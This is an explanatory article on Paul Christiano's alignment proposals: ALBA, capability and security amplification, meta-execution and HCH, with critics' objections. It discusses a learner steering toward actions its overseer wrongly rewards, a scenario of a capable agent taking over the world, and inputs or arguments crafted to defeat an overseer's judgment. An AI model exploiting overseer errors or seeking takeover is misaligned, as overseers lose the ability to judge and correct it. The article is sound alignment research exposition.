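# Paul Christiano's capability amplification and security amplification

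## Bootstrapping and the ALBA proposal

Capability amplification and security amplification are two research problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posed them in two essays in October 2016. Capability amplification is the problem of getting a stronger decision-maker out of many calls to a weak one. Security amplification is the problem of making the stronger one harder to attack than the weak one inside it. Christiano had met both problems in ALBA, a training scheme he published in February 2016, and he used the essays to study each one by itself.

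The scheme addresses a difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to receive more. In chess, the rules determine the reward. No such rules exist for advice on a medical treatment, so a person has to set the reward, which is then limited by how well that person can judge the advice. The problem gets worse once the program becomes more capable than its judge. A mistaken high reward trains the program just as effectively as a deserved one, so a capable program may come to specialise in actions that the judge wrongly rewards.

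Keeping the program weak would avoid the trouble but make the program less competitive. In his talk slides, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asked instead for aligned versions of whatever AI systems turn out to work, with nearly the same efficiency as the originals. He argued that without them, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

Christiano's idea was to make the *overseer*, the person or system whose judgments train an agent, more capable as the agent improves. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Amplification* uses many calls to a fast policy, A, along with time and tools, to carry out a slower and better policy. *Distillation* trains a new fast policy to reproduce what the slow one does, or to earn its approval. *Bootstrapping* alternates amplification and distillation, so that each trained agent helps to oversee the next.

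Distillation trains a fast copy of the amplified policy before the next round of amplification, which keeps running time from multiplying with each round. The October essays assume, for concreteness, a policy that runs in one second and an amplified version that may take a day, or 86,400 seconds. Without distillation, if a second round of amplification called that day-long version 86,400 times in sequence, a single answer would take about 237 years.

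### How ALBA works

ALBA stands for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", and Christiano presented it as an explicit proposal for aligned AI. The word "approval" matters. A later look back at his work, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, separates two foundations of the programme. One is the hope of building agents that do only what their supervisors would want them to do, and so would not lie to them, since the supervisors would not want lies. The other is the family of training methods that became iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). ALBA already joins the two, in a loop:

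1. B⁰ is a human. B⁰ rates the actions of a learner, A¹, which learns to choose the actions that B⁰ rates highest.
2. A¹ gets a long time to think and an external memory to write in. A¹ with these aids is B¹, which is slower than A¹ and, if all goes well, abler.
3. B¹ takes over the human's job and rates the actions of a new learner, A². With time and memory A² becomes B², which trains A³, and so on.

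In general, Bⁿ⁻¹ trains Aⁿ, and giving Aⁿ time and memory produces Bⁿ. A constant, cⁿ, caps the strength of each Aⁿ. The caps rise each round, but each must stay below the ability of that round's overseer, because the design depends on the overseer being more capable than the learner. A¹ therefore starts out weaker than a person.

Each learner is trained to maximize approval of its next action, not a total that accumulates over time, so all its foresight has to come from the overseer. If an action's benefit appears only after a year, Aⁿ will score well by taking it only if the overseer, Bⁿ⁻¹, can predict that benefit. This makes the learner less likely to pursue long plans of its own, and it makes planning depend entirely on the quality of the overseer's ratings.

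By January 2017, Christiano's slides described a looser version of the proposal. An expert first trains a weak agent by demonstration or feedback. The expert and agent then "work together and think longer" to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The human stays involved after the first round instead of handing the job over. Christiano's list of unsolved problems includes making the learning robust and ensuring that the human and agent, given extra time, outperform the agent alone "while remaining aligned".

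Christiano also wrote the scheme out as a Python program to make it precise. In his notes to the code, paulfchristiano's *alba*, he calls the system theoretical and warns that it has "deal-breaking problems" and definitely would not be aligned if somebody used it with powerful AI. One function performs the amplification step, turning an agent into a more powerful but slower agent, and a placeholder stands in for a strong learning algorithm. One variant does run, using a lookup table in place of the learning algorithm. The table memorises what the overseer did and asks the overseer again whenever a new situation comes up. Christiano wished users "good luck getting it to do anything". Because the table cannot generalise, it passes every new question back to the slow overseer, so distillation saves nothing.

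### Two lemmas and an induction

The argument for ALBA is structured like a proof by induction and rests on two lemmas. It uses the notion of an agent "aligned at capacity c", which Christiano later described as an agent that, for every input, tries to do what we want and has competence c.

- **Oversight lemma.** If Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and its capacity exceeds cⁿ, then the learner it trains, Aⁿ, is aligned at capacity cⁿ.
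- **Bootstrapping lemma.** If Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then Bⁿ, the same agent with time and memory, is aligned too, and its capacity exceeds cⁿ⁺¹.

The human B⁰ is aligned by assumption and more capable than c¹. The oversight lemma then gives an aligned A¹, the bootstrapping lemma gives an aligned and more capable B¹, and the two lemmas can be applied alternately for any number of rounds. Christiano argued for both lemmas informally but did not prove either. A failure at any level removes the support for every level above it. The bootstrapping lemma also has to guarantee a minimum improvement in each round. If extra time and memory make Aⁿ only slightly more capable, the next cap can rise only slightly, and if these gains shrink towards zero, the caps can level off.

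Christiano thought the oversight lemma was the weakest step. The intuition behind it is that A, knowing that B is more capable, would accept B's opinion of any action over its own, and so has no reason to aim at anything except what B approves of. But A could accept B's opinion of each single action and still choose the action on which B errs most. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and B judges 999 of them correctly but mistakes one harmful action for the best of all. A alone would misjudge a hundred, so it does well to trust B about any action named in advance. Training, however, rewards A for finding the action B rates highest, so it pushes A towards the harmful one, even though B judges the other 999 correctly.

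Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and alignment, puts the condition that B must meet more exactly. Let U(y) be how good an output y really is by B's standards, and B(y) the reward that B gives for it. Suppose B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict any error in it. Then, taking expectations over what A knows,

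E[B(y)] = E[U(y)] for every y,

and the output with the highest expected reward is also the output with the highest expected value. From A's point of view, chasing the reward and doing good work come to the same thing. The difficulty, as Arbital notes, is that B can be smarter than A and still fall short of this. An example shows how. Suppose B asks for an original poem and A copies an obscure one. B may be far better read than A and still not know that particular poem, while A knows perfectly well where the lines came from. So general superiority is not enough. B needs to know whatever A knows about this output and how A arrived at it, and the caps cⁿ do not secure that.

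### The essays of October 2016

Christiano attached a list of open problems to ALBA, and two of its entries anticipate the later essays.

"Does bootstrapping really help?" concerns the gain in ability that the bootstrapping lemma assumes. Time and a notebook clearly help with long division, but it is much less clear that they help with every task a stronger agent could do, since some tasks may not break into pieces that the weaker agent can handle. In his essay on capability amplification, first published on 2 October 2016, Christiano poses this as a separate problem: given a policy A, implement a better policy A⁺. In this notation, ALBA's Bⁿ is the amplification of Aⁿ.

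"Malicious inputs" concerns the words "for every input" in the gloss on alignment. The human at the bottom of the induction already fails that standard if it is read strictly. People judge badly when somebody tricks or threatens them, and Christiano expected human judgment to have many weak points of this kind, much as complicated software does. A learner that trains on a person's approval can inherit those weak points, and one that searches hard for high approval is likely to find them. The essay on security amplification, from 26 October 2016, therefore requires only that the human be fairly hard to exploit at the start, provided that every round makes harmful inputs harder to find.

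The loop came first, and the essays examine what it had presupposed. Christiano's terminology obscures this order a little, because he had earlier used "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification" for what he now called capability amplification, before dropping both terms as too broad. In his older writing, "bootstrapping" can therefore mean the amplification step alone. He still made the connection with ALBA explicit. In a round-up titled *my recent posts*, he used the heading "Building blocks of ALBA" and named meta-execution, a scheme in which copies of an agent each see only small pieces of the input, as his leading candidate for both capability and security amplification. He added that it was "totally unclear" how well it could work.

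### Does "aligned at capacity c" mean anything?

Both lemmas refer to agents that stay aligned while their capacity grows. *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* calls the proposal good in practice but denies that this notion makes sense in principle. Suppose a reward r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people can think up. The human trains A¹, B¹ trains A², and in the best case the rewards that successive overseers hand down converge on r. Eventually some Aⁿ is powerful enough to take over. It does so in full agreement with its overseer, because the two share an objective, and then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness. No agent in the chain changed its goal, but a reward that was good enough for a weak agent proved disastrous for a strong one. On this view, "aligned" has no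 meaning without a specified level of capability.

Christiano conceded that it was reasonable to question whether his abstractions make sense, and that this was "a likely place for my entire approach to break down". He still thought the example failed if "aligned" means "trying its best to do what we want". An overseer has not tried its best if it provides r when people can see that maximising r would make them lose control of the situation. An overseer can also try its best without full knowledge of human values. Christiano remarked that he did not know what his critic really wanted, even in mundane matters, but could still try to help.

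The critic answered that establishing what people want in exotic circumstances is the core problem, especially because people are easy to manipulate. Christiano granted that a learner that behaves well on its training data may "generalize catastrophically to unseen situations", which the critic took as a summary of the whole objection. Christiano regarded such failures as a general machine learning problem that would arise even with a perfect reward and that researchers could treat separately. The critic replied that, in that case, ALBA looks needlessly complicated.

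Another commenter pointed out a gap in the takeover scenario. Since ALBA's learners maximise just their next rating, an agent whose overseer judges well only in ordinary circumstances should be incompetent outside them, and so unlikely to be able to take over the world. This objection holds unless amplification, which is meant to extend the overseer's judgment, extends the ability to plan faster than the understanding of what people want. In that case, the critic's takeover scenario is possible again. Christiano's reading gives "aligned" a meaning separate from capacity, but it also turns the claim into one about motives on every input, including untested ones, which is far harder to check than good behaviour on familiar inputs.

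*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a 2017 assessment sympathetic to many of Christiano's intuitions, also contends that ALBA "is not amenable to formal analysis" at the present level of philosophical understanding. Analysing amplification would require modelling humans as reasoners with limited computing power. No existing model of such a reasoner would make a scheme like ALBA work, and showing that people fit the model would be a separate challenge. The assessment attributes much of the difficulty to a mismatch between the learning systems that ALBA aligns and the human deliberation that amplification has to build on. This leaves plausibility arguments, which give researchers little to act on.

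Christiano disagreed, and thought that theorists could analyse amplification and oversight with a realistic amount of philosophical progress, using notions such as optimisation power rather than models of bounded reasoning. In the discussion under the same assessment, he also lowered the target, saying that an aligned AI need not share the values people would reach after long reflection, so long as it is competent and helps them stay in control while they reflect. He did not expect a formal argument even for this, but hoped for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions that are supported by very good evidence.

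## How capability amplification builds a stronger policy from a weak one

*Capability amplification* (2016, republished in 2019) starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful AI system should do. A system that imitates people is limited by human ability, and one that does whatever looks good to people is limited by their judgment. A simple goal such as picking the winning move leaves out most of what people care about, and spelling out the rest would be a massive project. Christiano therefore leaves "good" undefined and looks for a procedure that people could apply repeatedly to improve a policy.

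The procedure has a day to carry out A⁺, which must be strictly better than the one-second policy A. It repeatedly receives an observation and produces an action. It may run any number of copies of A, and the people running it may also think for themselves or use any other tool. After the day ends, the procedure answers every further observation with a blank action, so A⁺ can be better than A just by handling a longer sequence of observations. A⁺ still qualifies as better even if it takes enormous resources to run.

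Christiano's example uses a limit of twenty seconds instead of a day. A person has to say whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble, and A cannot answer the question. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that it is done by measuring how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Since 2,000 divided by 360 is about 5.6, the person answers that sugar is about six times more soluble, using facts that A could supply but could not put together.

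### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano measures an amplification procedure by how far it can get if people apply it repeatedly. Let 𝒜 be a class of policies that people can run cheaply, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. Write A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is *reachable* from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜,

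A = P₀, P₁, …, Pₖ = C, with Pᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁ at every step.

Each policy in the chain may be worse than the amplification of the one before it. This allows for losses in distillation, since a fast policy will rarely match the slow one that trained it. The natural starting point is the trivial policy ∅, which always outputs a blank. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is what people can do from scratch. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

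An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a lower group 𝓛 and an upper group 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces a policy at least as good as any in 𝓗. Whenever a policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction with the starting policy and everything reachable from it in 𝓛, and the rest in 𝓗. Christiano wanted research to find both a procedure that reaches many policies and an obstruction proving that the procedure can reach no more.

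Christiano gives one obstruction with a proof. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The person hears a string at one bit per second and then reports the value of f for that string, and nobody can learn f in any other way. Let the amplification procedure last N seconds, and let 𝓛 contain every policy that somebody could build from a table of f for strings of up to N bits.

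1. By definition, the table is enough to run any policy A in 𝓛.
2. The person can hear at most N bits during the procedure, so the table can also stand in for the person.
3. The table is therefore enough to run all of A⁺, which means that amplification never leads out of 𝓛, however often people repeat it.
4. Because f is random, its values on short strings reveal nothing about its value on a string of N + 1 bits. There, a policy in 𝓛 can only guess.

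If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400. No number of rounds will produce the value of f for a string of 86,401 bits, even though the person could have reported that value after one more second.

This loss doesn't matter if f encodes only noise, since any other random bits would do as well, but f might encode facts about the person's values that take longer than a day to draw out. Christiano did not think losing such facts was serious, because an agent can help people stay in control before it knows their values in detail, and learn the rest later. He accepted that until then the agent would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things. One commenter objected that a fast enough machine could turn that risk into a catastrophe before formal control was of any use.

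In the worst case, f encodes knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy without f may then lose to a competitor that has it. The example is less artificial than it looks, because human experts have skills that they cannot fully put into words. In a later discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that amplification can drop facts about the world as long as it arrives at a good way of learning from data. His proposed test was whether a large enough group of people who had never trained in a skill could work out how to acquire it.

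Another commenter on the essay, Chris Leong, objected to reachability. The definition allows people to amplify a policy, choose a policy worse than the result and amplify that, but a worse policy may produce better results when amplified than a better one does. For example, a policy that guesses fairly well at physics questions but cannot say which facts it would need to be sure is better on its own than one that guesses badly but always lists the right facts, yet the second is probably more useful as a component. Leong concluded that the definition is of little use without a way to choose the best policy to amplify next, and he doubted that anybody could find one. His objection does not affect obstructions, since an obstruction rules out every chain of policies. But it does make a proof of reachability less useful, because the proof establishes that a chain exists without showing how to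 find it.

### From a second opinion to shared memory

Christiano describes a series of procedures, each of which removes a limitation of the previous one. The simplest uses two copies of the weak policy, A. One copy reads the observation and writes a hint. The other, the leader, reads both and then acts. Together they have twice as long to think as A alone, and even a mediocre hint can help the leader.

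In the next version, the leader can create copies of A at any time and ask them questions. The solubility example works this way, with a person as leader. However, the leader still has to come up with all the questions itself, and a copy that gets a question too hard for it cannot get help.

Recursion removes that limit by letting every copy create copies of its own. Ought, a research organisation, studied ways of dividing up human reasoning. Its survey *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates recursion with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and workers who each have fifteen minutes. The first worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, the worker asks for the sum of these two numbers and the remaining 5,019, and returns 1,761,669. Each question goes to a different worker, who sees only that question and may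 split it further. A worker who cannot multiply 5,019 by 300 can ask for 5,019 × 3 and add two zeros to the answer.

These workers have to read their questions in full, so they can't do even a simple task like sorting a list of a million entries, which is too long for any of them to read. Christiano's fourth procedure therefore adds a large external memory. The leader receives the address where the observation is stored instead of the observation itself. Any copy can run a program on the memory and see the result, and copies can send each other addresses, so a worker can ask whether a stored array looks like random bytes without reading it.

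### Meta-execution

*Meta-execution*, Christiano's leading candidate, is essentially a formal version of the shared-memory procedure. Its only objects are messages, which consist of text and pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for another message or an agent. An agent sees the text of a few messages and the labels in them. It can open a pointer, create a new agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or finish by composing its own reply.

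In Ought's arithmetic example, the first worker can hide the numbers behind pointers by asking "What is [300] × [5019]?" The next worker sees "What is #1 × #2?" and can open #2 to find 5019. The worker can instead ask another worker whether #1 equals 1. If it does, the answer is #2, and the worker can return that pointer without reading either number. Pointers can also represent a book, with each one opening to a sentence and a pointer to the rest.

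Messages and agents are *immutable*, meaning they never change. A worker who asks for a sorted version of a list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the old one. Likewise, after an agent answers a question, there are two versions of it, one that remembers the exchange and one from before it. Immutability keeps each worker's job simple, because the worker only has to find the reply that will most help whoever asked. If workers could alter shared data, they would also have to know who else was relying on it. A human worker's earlier state can't be saved, so Ought suggests handing the written record to a different person at each step and accepting the loss of any thoughts the previous person didn't write down.

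A budget keeps the process finite. The first agent might get a billion operations, and viewing a message or asking a question uses one. An agent that asks a question must give the recipient part of its budget, and gets back whatever the recipient doesn't use. An agent with no budget left must reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more.

The last ingredient is a level of indirection. Liam Donovan, a reader trying to understand the scheme, offered a best guess that without it, the process would begin with the specific question somebody wants answered. Meta-execution begins with the generic question of what the agent should do next. In the multiplication example, the workers would receive a pointer to a description of the situation. Even the words of the question would be behind further pointers, letter by letter if necessary. By asking small questions about the description,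 the workers would work out that the next step is to ask for 300 × 5019. A program would carry out that step, and the workers would begin again with the new situation. A single decision by one worker thus becomes a tree of decisions. This is a very indirect way to multiply, but its main purpose is probably security, since no worker has to take in the whole input.

The program also produces its final answer in pieces. To turn a message into text, it queries for the first character and then for the rest, and it can break each character down further until only yes-or-no questions are left.

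### Where repeated amplification leads

Let H be what a person can do in a day with every available tool except A. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation that uses H and A. Since ∅ contributes nothing, ∅⁺ uses only H. The next round, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, and because ∅⁺ is itself a computation with H, ∅⁺⁺ also reduces to H alone. The same substitution works for every later round, although the cost grows exponentially. Under some mild assumptions, Christiano argues, the sequence ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺, ∅⁺⁺⁺, … settles on a policy Ω that further amplification leaves unchanged:

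Ω⁺ = Ω.

Nobody could compute Ω, but it has a short description in terms of H and the procedure. If Ω cannot do a task, no amount of amplification from scratch will produce a policy that can.

Ω closely resembles HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), which Christiano defined in January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH* (republished in 2018). In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

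The definition does not always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on to the machine unchanged and repeats what comes back, any answer satisfies the definition. A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when chains of questions never end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Building up from ∅ avoids the ambiguity for questions that people break into ever smaller parts. If every chain of sub-questions stops within d steps, the answer no longer changes after d + 1 rounds.

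Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* replaces the human in HCH with any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If the trained model imitates perfectly, HCH can then settle every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle in exponential time. To find out what a computer does at step i, a worker asks a few questions about step i − 1, works out the change and replies. There may be exponentially many steps, but the number i remains short enough to write down. With pointers, which lift the limit on length, HCH can settle every question that any program can settle. But the workers in this proof simulate a program that somebody has already chosen, so the result leaves open whether they could have discovered a program worth running.

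### A textbook by people without calculus

Christiano's hardest case is about discovery of this kind. Suppose H has never encountered calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy of H lasts one day, which may be too short for a person to come to understand the theory, whatever they read. The copies would then have to write the book without any of them understanding its subject. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, which must still produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

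Christiano was nevertheless optimistic. A commenter on the HCH post asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the level below. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and noted that most people were less hopeful. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do about three million years of work in total. The commenter replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would do all day. Christiano's estimate depends on the answer to that question, which he did not give in that thread.

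Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). His agents also live for one day. They start with arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by the evening, and have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses curvature information from second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday picture that explains the method well enough for someone to build it, in the way that acceleration explains a second derivative. He thought it very unlikely that someone without calculus would invent such a picture.

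He acknowledged that the agents could succeed by operating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, that ran an intelligent program none of them understood. That would defeat the purpose, since their good intentions would have no influence over what the program did. He could not see any other way for them to succeed.

Christiano thought the disagreement was about how far people can decompose thinking, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two sides made different predictions and running the experiment. He also argued in the comments that people can divide up a theory as well as the work. If the theory is that reality is the only thing that satisfies constraints X and Y, one person can handle X and another Y. He argued that anything people can write down formally can be distributed this way, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster.

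This argument works well for checking or applying an existing theory, but it is weaker for inventing one, because somebody has to guess which constraints to write down. Christiano answered that a brute-force search through possible ideas could replace the flash of insight, leaving the task of judging candidates safely. Another commenter doubted that the pieces could be small enough. He thought it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could replicate any human intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add to it. With ten minutes each, he expected them to become "human transistors". A third commenter thought scientists might spend even a whole week just catching up. If they are right, the time each worker has matters far more than the number of workers. Christiano forecast fair demonstrations on tasks of this kind within one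 or two years. Two years later, he called progress reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

### Is the problem easier than alignment?

Christiano gives two reasons to expect capability amplification to be easier than building an aligned AI outright. People start with a policy only slightly weaker than the one they want, and the better policy is allowed to run very slowly.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, rejected the first reason in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a weak policy were enough to produce a stronger one efficiently, people could start with a random neural network, repeat the step and solve the entire problem. The derivation of Ω supports his argument, because every round reduces to computations with H. A can therefore save time but cannot add any ability that H and the procedure lack. A starting policy does more than save time only if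 it is already good and aligned, like a person working briefly on short inputs.

Shah thought the second reason was much stronger, and was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could outperform today's experts. But capability amplification divides the time into separate days, and each day's worker has to start from what the others managed to write down. This is the whole difficulty in the general relativity case, and giving each worker more time would remove it. Christiano's claim therefore holds for tasks that people know how to divide and is unproven for the rest. He did not insist on the claim, and acknowledged that the problem might turn out to be a restatement of the original one.

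He also considered capability amplification less tractable than the other problems he had set out, and an unlikely choice for machine learning researchers interested in alignment. He recommended it to people with a philosophical focus, because one way to make progress is to understand what good reasoning consists of. Mathematical proof already connects hard problems to long sequences of simple steps, and more general methods of this kind may exist. In the discussion of *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he agreed that confidence in any alignment scheme will require a better understanding of deliberation, though he preferred to work out exactly which parts people need to understand.

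Christiano suggested that experimenters start with humans, by taking what one person can do in an hour and trying to organise many such people to do better. He thought the most interesting obstacle would be concepts slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand. A closely related exercise, in which people with little time evaluate experts' arguments, might be easier to study. He expected it to involve most of the same difficulties, because a group that can reliably judge arguments is already close to being able to produce them.

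## How security amplification is meant to make attacks harder to find

A group that judges experts' arguments is useful only if nobody can easily write an argument that fools it. In the essay of 26 October 2016, Christiano defines the *security* of a policy as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. He says a policy behaves badly when it fails to do even roughly what people want. An *attack* is an input that makes the policy behave badly with high probability.

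Christiano considers how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how many there are, because a rare input can still be easy to find. For example, an assistant might misbehave only when a message contains its manufacturer's phone number. Almost no random message contains that number, but anybody can look it up.

As in capability amplification, the procedure can make calls to A for a day, but here A⁺ has to be significantly more secure than A. Running more copies of A is not enough, because extra copies protect against random failures but not against an attack that works on every copy for the same reason. Christiano imagines a team made up of copies of himself. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a sudden urge to do harm, the others will almost certainly be fine and can keep the bad one in check. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, it will persuade every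 copy who reads it.

Each round also has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose the easiest attack takes one day of work. If each round doubles the time required, an attacker needs 1,024 days after ten rounds, compared with 11 if each round adds one day. Christiano asked for multiplicative growth in at least one measure of difficulty. This is a weaker requirement than the one he set for capability amplification, where people have to be able to improve the policy in every direction.

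Christiano granted that "capability" in a broad sense includes security, but he separated the two problems because one might be possible without the other and because weaker claims are easier to test.

### What it could remove, and against whom

Security amplification probably cannot work if random inputs often make the starting policy fail. Christiano thought people were secure enough for it to work, because they could set up a policy that other people could not reliably exploit.

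The method would remove only the weak points that a learner inherits from humans, a problem that ALBA lists as "malicious inputs". Training can add other weak points, and some models may be unable to represent a secure policy. Security amplification also can't protect an overseer from the agent being trained, because each round ends with distillation, which already requires an overseer who can judge the learner.

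Within those limits, a judge with few weak points could make it safe to search much harder for actions that win high approval. Christiano considered this one of the most plausible ways to benefit from extensive search without losing alignment. It would not require the agents to become more capable from round to round.

Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the programme, asked how strong an attacker Christiano had in mind. Christiano said he would be happy to withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai could not see how this limit helped the defender, who can either prove the system secure or find and fix its flaws first. Nobody knows how to state the limit precisely enough to use it in a proof, and a defender even slightly less clever than the attacker will miss some flaws. Christiano proposed looking for a transformation that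 makes all bad inputs harder to find, without anybody having to identify them. He acknowledged that this did not use the limit on the attacker either.

### Small pieces and the magic phrase

Meta-execution is his candidate for that transformation. Each copy of A sees only a few messages and pointers, so most of what it reads comes from other copies and not directly from the attacker. Those copies try not to pass on anything that would make another copy fail. An attacker therefore has to choose an input that still does damage after the other copies have processed it.

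Christiano's simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, merely thinking of the phrase is enough, so the agent could fail after reading the first few letters and imagining the rest. It also does not know it has this weakness. A capable enough agent might discover the phrase and learn to avoid it, but Christiano does not count that as a solution, because the defence has to work against attackers who are better than the defender at finding weaknesses.

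In meta-execution, the copies can understand the sentence without any of them seeing its words together. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it. Others combine the answers into a description of the meaning, such as "the claim that #1 has property #2", where #2 points to the denial of some further property.

The copies still have to write messages to each other, and a message could contain the phrase by accident or because the attacker arranged it. Christiano proposes that the copies choose their wording partly at random. Suppose they restate a sentence in three steps, with ten equally good wordings at each step. An attacker who needs one exact result then has a one in a thousand chance of getting it on each attempt, even if they know exactly how the copies work. Reliability amplification, which reduces random failures, could then lower the remaining risk. These measures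 don't help if the phrase is common. Christiano would give up on an agent that fails on a phrase like "one more", because it was not secure enough to start with.

Treating every word of a long document this carefully would take a great deal of work, so Christiano would spread it over several rounds. One round divides a thousand-word message into sentences, and the next makes handling each sentence safer by dividing it into words.

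### Arguments that convince at every level

Splitting up words does not protect against an argument that is far more convincing than it should be. Suppose A reliably forms more accurate beliefs when it hears arguments from humans, and people want it to assess arguments from a much more intelligent system. Some of those arguments might persuade A of almost anything. However carefully the copies of A parse the text, one of them eventually has to decide whether the argument is good.

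Christiano suggests dividing up that decision too. A copy would work out a general way to handle the question "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" instead of reading a whole syllogism and consulting intuition. The copies would then have a record of the steps that led them to accept the conclusion, and could ask whether following those steps should have persuaded someone.

If they accept a bad argument anyway, either a single step or the record itself was misleading. If it was a step, another round can divide that step further. If it was the record, an attacker might have constructed an argument that convinces A and whose evaluation record also convinces A, and so on at every level. Such an argument would be a *fixed point*, which the procedure leaves unchanged, and would obstruct security amplification. However many rounds people ran, an attack would never be harder to find than that argument.

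Christiano was unsure whether to worry about this. He found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and suspected that an argument that survives so much scrutiny persuades for reasons people would endorse. But he defines security in terms of behaviour, so an argument that leads the policy to do something people do not want is an attack, however well it holds up under inspection. He thought it much more likely that meta-execution would fail earlier, because people would be unable to evaluate arguments in pieces.

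Some judgments may also rest on an intuition that nobody can break down. A person might answer a question within twenty seconds, be unable to explain the answer, and react irrationally to a few cases, such as a thought experiment about simulations and torture. The copies could randomly vary the details of such a case, look for reasons to distrust the intuition in that case, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. These checks catch an intuition that depends on odd details, but not one that is wrong in the same way in every variant.

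Much of this can be tested with human workers. Christiano proposed picking a simple idea and checking whether a group can make decisions without any member ever encountering it, even when somebody designs the inputs to bring it up. He had already tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which left him more optimistic about these claims but undecided about the practical value of meta-execution for programming. He also warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security.

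### How simple can an attack be?

Christiano later replaced some of these intuitions with a quantitative argument in an essay on universality and security amplification, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *April 2018 newsletter* (2018) listed. Suppose every question has a complexity, and a group can keep dividing complex questions into simpler ones until it reaches "foundational" questions, which are too simple to divide. If all the foundational questions are simpler than the simplest attack on one person, the group can break any attack into harmless pieces. Attacking the group would then require a more complex question than attacking an individual, and a group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

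To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing questions at random by any strategy he might use that is not actively malicious. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives complexity in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the average number of draws a person would need to find the question.

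Subquestions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose answering any question produces N subquestions, and several questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, all lead to the same subquestion Q′.

1. Half the time, the process picks a question and then one of its N subquestions. So µ(Q′) is at least (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.
2. Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q₁).
3. That is certain if Q₁ contributes less than 1/2N of the sum in step 1.

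For N = 16, the limit is 1/32, so somebody who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. The subquestion therefore has to discard about 5 bits of information. "When did #1 happen?" discards a lot of information, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. A worker who passes on nearly the whole question with one word changed discards almost nothing, so the argument doesn't establish that the new question is simpler. Christiano was sure his definition was not the right one and hoped somebody would improve it.

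Christiano then estimated how complex the simplest attack on a careful, well-briefed person might be. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produce about two million questions a year. He guessed that if they try to write dangerous questions, they will find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing questions at random. A year of their work is then equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, so a test equivalent to 10⁸ looks feasible. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. He did not know where in that range attacks would start to appear.

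In bits, 10⁸ is about 27 and 10³⁰ is about 100. Twenty-seven bits can specify only two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 equally likely words, although ordinary questions are more predictable and can be longer with the same number of bits.

Even a test that found no attacks would leave some doubt. If only one attack existed and it came up on average once in 10⁸ draws, a sample of 10⁸ would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but not the risk that the testers fail to recognise an attack. Dai raised this problem in 2016, arguing that some catastrophic failures will look normal to any human judge.

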